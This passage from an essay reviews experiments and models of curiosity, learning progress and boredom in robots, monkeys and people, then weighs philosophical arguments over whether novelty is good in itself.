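Researchers also disagree about the formula. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a machine should respond to the size of a change in its performance, whether for better or worse. If the patterned panel switched to a new pattern and errors jumped from 3 to 48, the usual formula would give a progress of −45 and drive the machine away just when there was something new to learn. With absolute values, the score would be 45 and the machine would investigate. But chance rises and falls on the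 random panel would no longer cancel out. They would average nearly 6 points a session, so the machine would need longer records to avoid the noisy-television problem.

### Learning without a goal

Oudeyer and his colleagues tried the rule on a four-legged robot on an infant's play mat. The robot could turn its head, bite, kick and make sounds. It was surrounded by a toy elephant, a hanging toy and a second robot that imitated its sounds. Nobody had programmed the first robot to learn in stages, but it did. It moved haphazardly at first, then practised one kind of movement at a time. Later it discovered what it could do with the toys, and then that the other robot would answer it.

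Oudeyer describes another robot that had to move a ball that was out of its reach. It could do this only by pushing a joystick to drive a toy crane, which could push the ball. A robot rewarded only when the ball moved would make random arm movements and almost never receive a reward to learn from. Oudeyer's colleagues instead let the robot choose its own goals according to its learning progress, without giving the ball any special priority. It practised moving its hand and happened to discover the joystick. Practising with the joystick led it to the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball.

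Oudeyer thinks infants are in a similar position. A baby who wants sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard can't work out the value of learning to climb on a chair, because he has never thought of climbing on one. He would do better to forget the sweets and play. An agent can calculate the value of information only for discoveries it can already imagine. For a bounded agent that can't imagine the most useful ones, pursuing learning for its own sake may be the best available way to get other things.

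Learning progress doesn't explain why Yudkowsky wanted novelty at the middle level. Breathing teaches a healthy adult nothing, so a creature that cared only about learning progress would have as much reason to tire of breathing as of replaying one level of Super Mario Brothers. The explanation would need a separate rule about which activities may become boring.

### Do people notice their own progress?

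Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 adults a game much like the example with the panels. Participants saw four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined what they ate. In the next, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the hardest learnable family, the answer depended on both features together. In the last, the answers were random.

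After fifteen guesses with each family, participants made 250 more and could switch between families whenever they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 to choose whatever they wished. Everybody received one dollar, however well they did.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's choices from two numbers for each family, calculated from that person's last fifteen guesses. One was the percentage of correct guesses (PC). The other was learning progress (LP), the change in that percentage between the earlier and later guesses. They gave each family a score

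U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

and found the weights w₁ and w₂ that best fitted each person's choices. For nearly three-quarters of people, using both numbers worked better than using either one alone or assuming random choices. This was true in both groups, so people didn't need instructions to learn before their choices reflected progress.

People who relied mainly on progress also learned more. Of these, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of people who mostly chose families because they were getting them wrong. The second group also spent more of their time on the random monsters.

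The evidence that people generally like progress is weaker. Recent progress helped to predict people's choices, but the average weight on it was only slightly above zero. Individual weights varied so much that many must have been negative, meaning that progress put those people off.

Neither group as a whole preferred the families of intermediate difficulty. People who could choose freely spent 33% of their time on the easiest family and between 21% and 23% on each of the others. Those expecting a test spent 37% of their time on the random family, more than on any other. Perhaps they assumed it had a pattern because the researchers had asked them to learn about all four families.

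Poli, Meyer and Mars, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, also found that people stayed longer where they were learning faster. When they moved on, both the progress they expected and how new the next environment looked affected where they went. So a theory based only on learning progress leaves out part of what attracts people.

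### What will be useful later?

In the learning-progress models, a machine is rewarded for improving at anything, whether or not it will ever need the skill. Dubey and Griffiths, in *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017), instead asked what people should be curious about to be ready for whatever they meet next. They developed the idea further in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020).

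Suppose a person has met a certain problem h times. She now has a probability c of knowing how to deal with it, where

c = 1 − e^(−h).

If p is the probability that the problem will come up again, the value of her knowledge is the total of p × c over all problems. Meeting this one a little more often raises that value at the rate

p × e^(−h),

and Dubey and Griffiths propose that her curiosity roughly follows this number. What she should be curious about therefore depends on how p is related to h. If every problem is equally likely to come up, p is the same for all of them and the newest is the most worth learning. If the problems she has met most often are also the likeliest to return, p rises with h and her curiosity is proportional to h × e^(−h).

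| Times met (h) | Chance of knowing the answer (c) | Curiosity if all problems are equally likely | Curiosity if familiar problems are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Only the last column peaks in the middle. Dubey and Griffiths illustrate the difference with someone in San Francisco, who has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If she accepts a job there, Kakamega's weather becomes more worth knowing about than San Francisco's.

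The last column can't fully explain anyone's curiosity, because it assigns no value to things a person has never encountered. Someone who followed it exactly would learn about new things only by chance. Dubey and Griffiths describe their two environments as extremes, and most lives presumably fall somewhere in between.

In a test of the theory, 253 adults rated forty trivia questions on how confident they were of knowing the answer and how curious they were to find out. The experimenters had divided them into two groups, and in both, curiosity was highest at moderate confidence. George Loewenstein had explained such results in 1994 by proposing that people are curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge, which requires knowing something already. But confidence was only weakly related to curiosity. The correlation was 0.2, so confidence accounted for only about 4% of the variation in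 curiosity.

People could then see any answer they liked, but had to wait ten seconds for each one. Afterwards they would take a quiz on ten of the questions and earn eight cents for each correct answer. The experimenters told one group that questions they felt confident about were more likely to appear, and these people most often looked up answers they were moderately confident about. The experimenters told the other group that all the questions were equally likely to appear, and these people were most likely to look up the answers they were least sure of.

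Another experiment used three games in which people unlocked boxes by finding sequences of one, three or six key presses. When each game was equally likely to appear in a final round for money, people used 14 of their 30 practice guesses on the medium game and 9 on the hardest. When the hardest game had an 80% chance of appearing, they used 16 guesses on it and 9 on the medium game.

These results show that people can change what they study when its usefulness changes. They are weaker evidence about curiosity, because looking up answers and practising both helped people earn money. Even a student who hates chemistry will revise the questions most likely to improve her marks. Dubey and Griffiths count any search for information as curiosity, whatever its motive, so their choice experiments can't show that people wanted the answers for their own sake. The ratings are better evidence of such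 a desire, since people gave them before learning how the experimenters would pick the quiz questions. Those ratings had a weak peak in the middle, as one would expect if people usually assume the future will resemble the past.

### When the peak is missing

Other studies have found no peak. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* compared how long young children looked at scenes with different numbers of visible edges, a rough measure of visual complexity. Older infants appeared to prefer the more complex scenes, but the number of edges made no clear difference to younger infants or toddlers.

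Defenders of the curve can suggest that the scenes weren't complex enough to reach its falling side, or that younger infants couldn't see all the edges. Both explanations are reasonable, but if one is always available, no result can count against the curve. A better test is whether the preferred level of complexity changes as people learn. Someone who likes moderately difficult puzzles should want harder ones after a month of practice. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports such a shift. In Dubey and Griffiths's experiment, people who had first practised all three games for longer moved on to the hardest one sooner. A fixed liking for medium complexity wouldn't produce either result.

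### Wanting to learn, or wanting what learning brings

Even if people's preference for novelty followed a perfect upside-down U, that wouldn't show whether novelty is a means or an end. People might seek moderate novelty because they expect to use what they learn. Or they might have evolved to enjoy making progress, as they evolved to enjoy sugar. They would then want to learn for its own sake, but their preference for moderate novelty would still reflect why that desire evolved.

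To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change how useful something is without changing how much there is to learn from it. Dubey and Griffiths did this by changing which questions or games were likely to come up, and people's choices shifted toward those that would earn them more money. So people treat some learning as a means. Ten and colleagues' experiment suggests, though less clearly, that people also value learning for its own sake. Of the 186 people who could choose freely, 52 mastered all three learnable families, though guessing would have earned them the same dollar. They may have enjoyed learning, but they had to complete 250 guesses anyway and may have wanted to do well.

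The results on learning progress are also relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that a desire for novelty isn't the most efficient way to explore. A desire for progress fades when there is nothing left to learn, so it is more efficient than a fixed bonus for anything unfamiliar. But it still wastes effort if the agent already knows what it needs. The robot that learned to move the ball also learned many other tasks, while an engineer who understood the joystick and the crane could have taught it only the necessary steps.

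*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that people's curiosity doesn't depend on how much effort they expect an answer to take. An efficient planner would consider that effort before deciding whether to investigate. But people may still explore efficiently, since they could be equally curious about two questions and choose the one that's easier to answer.

Dubey and Griffiths accept that people can be curious about things that aren't useful to know. They call British detective dramas "the donuts of curiosity", because if there were a murder among your own friends, it would be very useful to know who did it, and good acting makes a fictional murder feel just as important. If so, viewers overestimate how useful the answer will be. That might be true of someone absorbed in the story. But a viewer can remind herself that the victim never existed and that the murderer's name will be no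 use to her, and still stay up to find out who did it.

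## Do people seek novelty when it brings them no advantage?

A viewer who stays up an extra hour to find out who committed a fictional murder gives up sleep for information she knows she will never use. An experiment needs the same features to show that people want novelty for its own sake. The information must be unable to improve any later choice. People must give something up to get it, since they will glance at almost anything that takes no effort or sacrifice. They must also know that it is useless, because otherwise they may be seeking it in the mistaken hope that it will help.

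Someone who meets all these conditions may still be acting from habit. New information is useful so often that people might keep collecting it in a laboratory even when it has no use there, much as they reach for the light switch during a power cut.

### One choice left

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game much like the visitor's choice of restaurant. Players choose between two slot machines whose average payoffs they don't know. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, and in some games the player sees three payoffs from one machine and one from the other. She then chooses freely, once in a short game or six times in a long one. Psychologists call this the horizon task, where the horizon is the number of free choices.

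In a short game, the player should pick the machine that looks better, because she has no later choices to improve. In a long game, what she learns from her first choice can improve the next five. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes a version in which payoffs vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points. With that much variation, a player who begins with no idea of the averages should start a long game with the less familiar machine even if it looks almost 4 points worse, counting only what she would learn from that one play.

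Wilson and colleagues found that people chose the less familiar machine more often when they had more choices to come, which the researchers called directed exploration. People also chose less consistently in long games, which the researchers called random exploration. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, found the same pattern in forty Princeton students. So people treat at least some of their exploring as a means to an end.

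The usual score can't show whether people also want novelty for its own sake. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* defines directed exploration as the change in information-seeking between short and long games. If Alice picks the less familiar machine in 70% of short games and 85% of long ones, while Ben picks it in 40% and 55%, both score 15 points. The subtraction removes whatever made Alice so much keener on unfamiliar machines in both kinds of game.

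The researchers have a good reason to subtract, because people also differ in how much they seek or avoid ambiguous options, as *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out. Ben may like novelty as much as Alice does but dislike uncertainty more. His choices in short games show only the combined effect of these two preferences.

### Paying for early news

In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) let monkeys gamble for water. The monkeys could choose a gamble that showed at once whether they had won or one that showed the result later. The University of Rochester, where some of the researchers worked, stressed that early news did not bring the water sooner.

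The monkeys reliably gave up water for information they couldn't act on. According to HR Career's *Gambling gains only part of the game*, they chose the informative gamble even when its winnings were up to 25% smaller, and they were more curious when the stakes were higher.

But experimenters can't tell a monkey that the information is useless. In the wild, an animal that learns early that no water is coming can look elsewhere, so the monkeys may have been following a rule that works well there.

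The monkeys may have preferred to see the signals without wanting to know the outcome. A signal that regularly comes before water can become rewarding in itself, like the sound before food in Hull's theory. Suppose a monkey wins half its gambles, and seeing a winning signal adds 3 points of value for it while seeing a losing signal takes away 1. The signals then add an average of 1 point per gamble, so the monkey will prefer to see them even if it has no interest in reducing its uncertainty.

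In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) found that monkeys searched for signals that predicted rewards, even though looking earned them nothing. A desire to reduce uncertainty and an attraction to signs of a coming reward both helped to explain where the monkeys looked.

People also prefer some kinds of news to others. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, people who had taken a placebo sought more information about possible gains than about possible losses. Someone who wanted information only for its own sake should care equally about both. The difference disappeared in people who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that enhances dopamine's action in the brain.

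Waiting without knowing the outcome may also be unpleasant. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute reports that mice chose information more often when they had to wait longer for a drink, which would fit with a dislike of uncertainty. It also mentions the possibility that knowing what is coming makes anticipation more enjoyable. Under either explanation, the mice seek information because it makes the wait more pleasant.

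These experiments also involve very little novelty. A monkey that finds out whether it has won learns one fact about one gamble, like the diner who checks which chef is cooking.

### Risking a shock to learn a trick

The solution to a magic trick offers more to learn. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 people short films of professional magicians. After each trick, they rated how curious they were about the solution and saw a wheel of fortune showing their chance of winning, which ranged from one in six to five in six. They then chose whether to bet. If they bet and won, they might see the secret after the experiment, and if they lost, they could expect an electric shock. They had already felt a sample shock and wore the electrodes throughout. In other rounds, the prize was food, and the researchers had asked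 everyone to arrive hungry.

People bet less often when a shock was more likely and more often when they were more curious. Each one-unit rise in the curiosity rating multiplied the odds of betting by about 3.2, which would raise a 50% chance of betting to 76%. The corresponding figure for food was 3.1, so curiosity influenced betting about as strongly as appetite did.

To check whether curiosity made people too optimistic about the wheel, Lau and colleagues asked another 29 people to estimate their chance of winning before they decided. People didn't give noticeably higher estimates when they were more curious, and for the magic tricks the evidence favoured a model in which curiosity had no effect on the estimates by about 175 to 1. These people also accepted more risk when they were more curious, so they seem to have bet despite understanding the danger.

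Another 61 people made similar choices in a brain scanner. About half of them saw magic tricks and the others read trivia questions. Curiosity again made people more willing to risk a shock, though food now had a stronger effect than curiosity, perhaps because preparing for the scan had left them hungrier. People had more activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in reward, when they accepted a bet, whether the prize was knowledge or food. Lau and colleagues think curiosity produces an urge like the one a hungry person feels when reading a menu.

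*Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026) reports greater activity in part of the same region when people chose to find out about an outcome they had missed. Such findings help explain why curiosity can be so hard to resist, but they can't show that people want answers for their own sake, because the striatum also responds to the prospect of money, which most people want for what it buys.

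The answers may also have been useful. Lau and colleagues call them trivial, but a person who learns how a trick works can explain it to friends, and Hanson would expect that to matter. The experimenters could have reduced the motive to share by making everyone promise to keep the answers secret. They could also have asked people what they planned to do with the answers.

Electric shocks can themselves arouse curiosity. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, participants spent time alone with their thoughts and a device that gave four types of shock. A large majority tried all four. More people shocked themselves in the first study than in the second, where participants could sample each intensity beforehand. This difference is consistent with curiosity, since the samples left them with less to learn. Many said afterwards that they had been curious.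 But some had tested the device because they distrusted the experimenters, and a few gave themselves hundreds of shocks, which is hard to explain as a search for novelty.

### Fifty pictures that lead nowhere

If people value novelty for its own sake, they may keep seeking it after finding the best prize available. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, using a maze of 61 pictures. Participants moved between pictures by clicking one of three disks. Six pictures formed a path to a prize, and two were traps that sent people back towards the start. From the fourth picture on the path, one disk led into a set of fifty randomly connected pictures. Each of these had one disk that led back to the path and two that led to another random picture. The set resembles the noisy television that trapped surprise-seeking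 machines, except that participants could choose to leave.

The participants knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a prize five times. They didn't know that the path almost always led to the same prize, which the researchers had picked at random for each person. The researchers excluded six people and analysed the remaining 57. Of these, 21 kept finding 2 francs and had good reason to look for something better. Another 17 found 4 francs on their first success, so they had no financial reason to explore further.

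People searched less when they had found a better prize, with a correlation of about −0.5 between the prize's value and the length of the search. This suggests that their exploring depended partly on what they could hope to gain. Still, some people in the 4-franc group kept going back into the random pictures.

The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the later rounds as in the earlier ones, whereas an agent seeking information gain would have searched less as it learned how the maze worked. Being lost doesn't explain this persistence, since when the researchers asked all the participants to draw the connections afterwards, 30 of the 57 reproduced the entire route from the traps to the end of the path, and at least three-quarters got any given link right.

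Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared several simulated agents with the human players. An agent attracted to pictures it had rarely seen matched most people's choices better than agents that sought information gain or surprise, or one with no built-in reward for exploring. It predicted just over 40% of choices in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with a third for guessing. In *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues had used a maze with no random region and also concluded that novelty drives people's exploration before they find their first reward.

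However, novelty here means only rarity, as it does in Gruaz and colleagues' simulations. If the rarity-seeking model is right, people were drawn to unfamiliar things even when there was little to learn from them, which a theory of learning progress wouldn't predict. But the model had about 30 adjustable parameters, and its designers say they can't be confident it describes how people think.

The 4-franc group is more relevant because its members knew they had found the top prize. But they lost only time by seeking novelty. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare them with people who scroll endlessly through videos when they have better things to do. Participants in an experiment, however, may have nothing better to do, and may find fifty unfamiliar pictures slightly more amusing than clicking through the same six again.

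### Boredom as a signal

In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and his colleagues proposed that boredom responds to opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative a person gives up. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) summarises the theory as the claim that boredom makes people leave a task so that they can use their limited mental resources on something more valuable.

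Suppose a pupil gets 4 points of value an hour from a worksheet and could get 7 from reading a novel in her bag. She loses 3 points an hour by continuing with the worksheet, so she feels bored and wants to stop. If the teacher takes the novel away and the pupil's next best option is worth only 2 points an hour, she should feel less bored, even though the worksheet is the same.

This doesn't explain why a clerk is bored by a well-paid routine when nothing else he could do would pay as much. To explain that, we would have to suppose that boredom also responds to what he could be learning. Danckert gives it such a role in *Boredom* (2019), suggesting that it may signal when an animal should switch between exploring and exploiting.

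Yu and colleagues built a similar artificial agent, which they compare to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog enjoys getting better at predicting where the ball will go. Once it can predict a certain throw, that throw stops being rewarding, so the child has to invent another to keep the dog interested. Without this boredom, an agent could fixate on a few interesting results. In their tests, agents that could get bored built consistently better models of their surroundings than curious agents that couldn't.

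Geana and colleagues looked for a link between boredom and learning. In their first experiment, 25 students guessed numbers between 0 and 100 and scored more points for closer guesses. In some games, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, which the students could learn. In others, the numbers were completely random. In a third kind, the students saw each number before guessing it.

The students found the games with visible numbers the most boring, even though these were the easiest way to score. They found the learnable games the least boring, and the random games came in between. When the researchers grouped similar games together, how quickly the students' guesses were improving accounted for about a quarter of the variation in boredom. But if boredom depended only on learning, the random games should have been as dull as the games with visible numbers. The students may still have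 been hoping to find a pattern, or surprises may have kept them entertained.

The second experiment gave students a reason to put up with boredom by paying them 12 dollars plus a performance bonus of up to 7 dollars. Each game could last for a hundred guesses, but students could press a button at any time to switch to another game of a random kind. The session took about fifty minutes however many games they played. Nobody stayed to the end of any game, even when the answers were on the screen. The students spent longest on the learnable games and gave up points to leave the ones they had nothing to learn from.

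Geana and colleagues suggest that trying more games might have helped the students tell learnable games from random ones sooner. But a student who wanted only points had no use for that information. Her best plan was to press the button until a game with visible numbers came up, which would take three presses on average from any other game, and then play all hundred rounds. She would never need to tell the other two kinds apart. If she left for a random game, she would miss by 25 on average even with the best possible guess.

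This is some of the best evidence that people give up rewards for novelty, but the bonus was small, and the students may not have worked out the best plan. The paper also reports 20 participants, while one of its statistical tests implies 24, so its exact figures may not be reliable.

In the third experiment, forty students played the horizon task for twenty minutes, knowing what they would have to do next. Those expecting an interesting video found the game more boring than those expecting to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. Since the game was the same for everyone, this supports the opportunity-cost theory. But losing interest in the game couldn't get the students to the video any sooner, so the theory has to allow for some error.

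Students who were more bored also explored more, but the relationship was clear only in the long games, where exploring could help (p = 0.02, compared with 0.17 in the short games). If boredom made people want novelty regardless of its use, the more bored students should also have chosen the unfamiliar machine more often when they had one choice left. The study was too small to rule out such an effect, and a significant result in only one kind of game doesn't prove that the relationship differs between the two.

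### Age and temperament

People differ widely from the average, and Hanson thought that plenty of them want little novelty. Several researchers have used the horizon task to compare people. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism for reduced random exploration in older adults* (2025) reports that older people explored less at random. Random exploration means choosing less consistently, which a person can do without any interest in what is new, so this result doesn't show that older people cared less about new things.

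PsyPost's *Research says teens young adults explore differently* describes a similar comparison of 149 people aged 12 to 28. Such studies can show how people of different ages adjust to the number of choices they have left. To find out whether the desire for novelty itself fades with age, researchers would have to measure how often older people give up rewards to explore when what they learn can't improve a later choice, and account for how much they dislike uncertainty.

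*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links people's search for information to how steeply they discount future rewards. We would expect this link if people explore to gain later rewards, since impatient people should stop exploring sooner.

People's exploration also seems to be a fairly stable trait. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality and psychiatric assessments* (2025) reports that researchers could measure it across several gambling tasks, but it wasn't related to personality questionnaires. A person may therefore love travel and unfamiliar food without being especially keen to try a second slot machine, and we may learn little from these tasks about the desire Yudkowsky had in mind.

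Yu and colleagues cite findings that people who crave new sensations become bored more easily. Danckert describes people prone to boredom as going over their options without choosing one, and soon losing interest when they do choose. They feel a strong push to do something else but gain little from it, so boredom clearly doesn't always lead to useful exploring.

### Habit or end?

The table compares the experiments by the conditions that evidence for novelty as an end would have to meet.

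| Experiment | Could the information help later in the experiment? | What did it cost? | Did participants know it couldn't help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines, one choice left | No | Any difference in expected payoff | Yes, if they understood the rules |
| Monkeys gambling for water | No | Up to a quarter of the winnings | Nobody could tell them |
| Magic tricks and trivia | No | The risk of a shock | Probably, but it might help them elsewhere |
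| Maze of pictures, 4-franc group | No | Time | Yes, if they remembered the prizes |
| Leaving number games with visible answers | Not if they wanted only points | Points, and perhaps part of a bonus | They could have worked it out |

All these results are compatible with a habit of exploring that is usually useful. A monkey that has lived where early information is useful will want early information. A person who has benefited from answers all her life may take a small risk to get another without considering how she would use it.

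If novelty-seeking is a habit, it should weaken once it stops bringing rewards, as Hull's learned rewards do, while a desire for novelty should last as long as there is something new. The 2-franc group kept searching as much as before, which suggests a desire, but they could still hope for better prizes. The 4-franc group would be a better test if it played many more than five rounds. Geana and colleagues found that boredom increased over the session in all three kinds of number game. That doesn't look like a weakening habit, though the students may have been getting tired.

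Some versions of the habit explanation are compatible with the view that people want information for its own sake. Wang and Hayden (2020), in *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity*, define curiosity as a desire for information without a strategic motive. They propose that it exists because it makes animals learn things that later prove useful. Geana and colleagues similarly suggest that information may have acquired its own value through evolution or experience. If the habit is a desire like this, the person wants the answer for its own sake, and only the origin of her desire is instrumental. The two explanations conflict only if she is following a routine without caring about the result, or if she vaguely expects some benefit.

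Lau's experiment suggests that people weren't just following a routine, because they took greater risks for the answers they wanted more. But they may have expected to use the answers after they left. The students in the number games had no obvious use for what they might learn, in the laboratory or outside it, so they are less likely to have expected a benefit. But they may have wanted relief from boredom more than they wanted novelty.

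A better test would let people decide in advance. The experimenter could explain that nothing in the games would be useful afterwards, then let each student choose between fifty minutes of visible numbers for 19 dollars and fifty minutes of varied games for 16. Someone who switches only out of unthinking habit should take the extra 3 dollars. Someone who wants novelty for its own sake may well give up the 3 dollars for the varied games, but so may someone who merely dreads being bored. To tell those two apart, the experimenter would need a way to make the visible numbers painless without making them more interesting.

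## Is novelty good in itself, or only something we evolved to want?

A student who gives up 3 dollars for fifty minutes of varied games may want novelty for its own sake, but what she wants may not be worth having. Whether novelty makes a life better is an ethical question that experiments with slot machines can't answer. People who think it does usually start from the intuition that someone who repeated one pleasant day for ten thousand years would be missing something, even if she never complained. Critics reply that we would have this intuition whether or not it was true, because evolution gave our ancestors a taste for exploring.

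### The debunking argument

A debunking argument weakens a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Someone may feel sure that a certain bakery is the best in town, then remember that she got the idea from the bakery's own poster. The bakery may still be the best, but her feeling sure is no longer evidence for it. Applied to novelty, the argument has three steps:

1. People value novelty because exploring helped their ancestors survive and have children.
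2. Exploring would have helped them just as much if novelty had no value of its own.
3. The fact that people value novelty is therefore no evidence that it is good in itself.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks why people care whether their lives are interesting. His first hypothesis is that they inherited an instinct for learning or a bias towards exploring. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, the host paraphrases a broader version of the idea, that people evolved to value the things they had to do to survive. On this account, people came to value these things for their own sake, and may go on valuing them when nobody needs them any more.

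The usual reply is that if a desire's evolutionary origin were enough to discredit it, almost everything people care about would be discredited too. Parents who loved their children raised more of them, and people with loyal friends got help in bad years, so selection would have favoured love and friendship even if neither had any value of its own. Yet someone who learns this about friendship doesn't conclude that her friends matter only as a source of help.

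Some debunkers accept that result. Others make an exception for pleasure and pain. They say a person with a toothache doesn't have to rely on an evolved belief that pain is bad, because she can feel how bad it is. We have no such direct evidence that novelty is good, except when we enjoy it, and then the enjoyment may be all that is good about it.

The strength of the debunking argument depends on what makes things good. If something is good for a person because she would still want it after learning the facts and thinking them over, then it doesn't matter where a desire that passes this test came from. If things are good regardless of what anyone wants, evolved desires are poor evidence of what is good, and the debunker has a case against both novelty and friendship. On either view, we can't reject novelty as a good because we evolved to want it and still accept friendship, which we also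 evolved to want.

Few people who understand why humans evolved a taste for sugar think that sweetness would improve the life of someone who didn't enjoy it. Most people value friendship for more than enjoyment, and would feel cheated if a friend turned out to have been pretending, even if they had enjoyed their time together. To decide whether novelty is more like sweetness or friendship, we have to consider it apart from the enjoyment it brings.

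### Bored with films, bored with strangers

The programmer Wei Dai challenged Yudkowsky in his 2009 post *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity*, which a reader quotes in *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity*. He asked how much people would pay to see a film once and to see it a hundred times, and then how much they would pay to save one stranger and to save a hundred. In both cases, most people would pay far less than a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky treated the first pattern, boredom, as a gift from evolution and the second, scope insensitivity, as a mistake to correct. Wei Dai thought both were probably adaptations, so their origin couldn't explain the difference in treatment.

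One reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the film stays the same while the strangers are different people. A fairer comparison with the film would be saving the same man a hundred times.

Another reader suggested that one rule could produce both of Yudkowsky's verdicts. If value grows with the square root of the total, seeing a film once is worth 1 and seeing it a hundred times is worth 10. But a rescuer adds lives to a world that already has eight billion people, where each life adds almost exactly as much value as the one before, so saving a hundred people is worth very nearly a hundred times as much as saving one. A third reader objected that each addition is tiny by then, which is true but doesn't affect the comparison between one life and a hundred.

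Wei Dai's own explanation counts against novelty as a separate good. He thought that nobody values watching a film apart from the good feelings it produces, so once those feelings fade, watching it again adds no value. Some people do value strangers' lives apart from how it feels to save them. He asked anyone arguing for valuing lives this way to check that the argument wouldn't apply equally well to watching the film again.

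### Four tests

Yudkowsky's defenders need cases in which novelty still seems valuable after its usual companions have gone.

**Knowing every option.** Suppose the visitor choosing between restaurants knows from an infallible guide that she would rate the Thai dinner 7 and the Georgian dinner 6. She has nothing to find out about which is better, so more information has no value for choosing. If it still seems worthwhile for her to try Georgian food once, the reason must lie in the experience itself. She can still learn what it tastes like. If she had already eaten every dish and remembered each one perfectly, there would be no novelty left to want, and any remaining wish for a change would be satiation.

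Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a fully predictable sport, in which a computer knows each weightlifter's genes and training plan and predicts without error what they will lift in a year's time. The reviewer doubts that anyone would find such a contest exciting. It lacks suspense, which people can enjoy without learning much. A football supporter, for example, may be gripped by a match that teaches her nothing about football. Our reluctance to live in a fully predictable world may therefore be a reluctance to give up the pleasure of suspense.

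Suppose a dying woman has time to read one more novel, either her favourite or one she has never read. As on the visitor's last evening in town, she will have no later use for anything she learns. Suppose also that she last read the favourite ten years ago and would enjoy it slightly more than the new book, so she isn't tired of the favourite or hoping for a more exciting read. Some people will still think she would do well to read the new book, but many would want the old favourite, or an old friend, on their own last day. They may value novelty and value something else more, but their choice suggests that novelty has only modest value when it is no longer useful.

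If a machine tried every restaurant for a woman and brought her the best dinners without telling her what it had learned, she would get all the benefits of discovery without discovering anything. If her life seems poorer for it, then something about finding things out has value apart from the dinners, though it needn't be novelty. *Book Review* reports Bostrom's point that a helicopter can already take people to the summit of Everest, yet climbers regard that as cheating. Someone who has climbed the same mountain twenty times would refuse the helicopter too, because he wants to do the climbing himself.

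The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, worries about machines that make scientific discoveries. If machines discover everything, people can no longer devote their lives to being the first to discover something. He thinks this could be an irreparable loss if discovery were valuable in its own right, but he has come to doubt that it is. In his view, a discovery matters because of what follows from it, including the discoverer's joy.

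Lederman discusses what is new to humanity, whereas novelty here means what is new to the learner. A student who works through a proof that a machine found last year has lost the chance to find it first, but the proof is no less new to her. A helper takes novelty away from her only if it withholds what it knows, or if she doesn't bother to learn something because the helper already knows it.

Many readers have wished they could read a favourite book again for the first time. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) mentions forgetting as a way an immortal person might renew old desires. Suppose a reader could erase her memory of a book after each reading. The book would be new to her every time, and she would learn from it again. After a hundred readings, she would have had a hundred novel experiences but would know the contents of only one book.

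If this seems a poor way to spend one's evenings, novelty from moment to moment can't be all that people value. They may also want their understanding to grow, which it doesn't here, or they may dislike having someone interfere with their memories. Yudkowsky felt this dislike strongly when he imagined, in *In Praise of Boredom*, having to choose between eternal boredom and losing what he knew about how minds work. He thought that removing that knowledge and everything that led to it would more or less destroy him as the person he was. People are much less horrified by natural forgetting, and a woman who rereads a detective story after thirty years is glad if she can't recall the murderer.

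The table shows how three people would respond if each cared about only one thing.

| Case | Cares only about enjoyment | Cares only about new experiences | Cares only about growing understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has tried everything and remembers it | Picks the most enjoyable option | Has nothing left to want | Has nothing left to want |
| Last day, with the favourite book slightly more enjoyable | Rereads the favourite | Reads the new book | Reads the new book |
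| Helper that keeps its knowledge to itself | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| Erasing the memory of a favourite book | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |

Only the last case separates the second person from the third. Someone who wants a steady supply of new things but would still refuse the erasure probably wants growth, and novelty is a necessary part of growth because no one can come to understand more without meeting something new. Novelty would then be a means, though in a different sense from the one Hanson had in mind.

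### The best moment, played again

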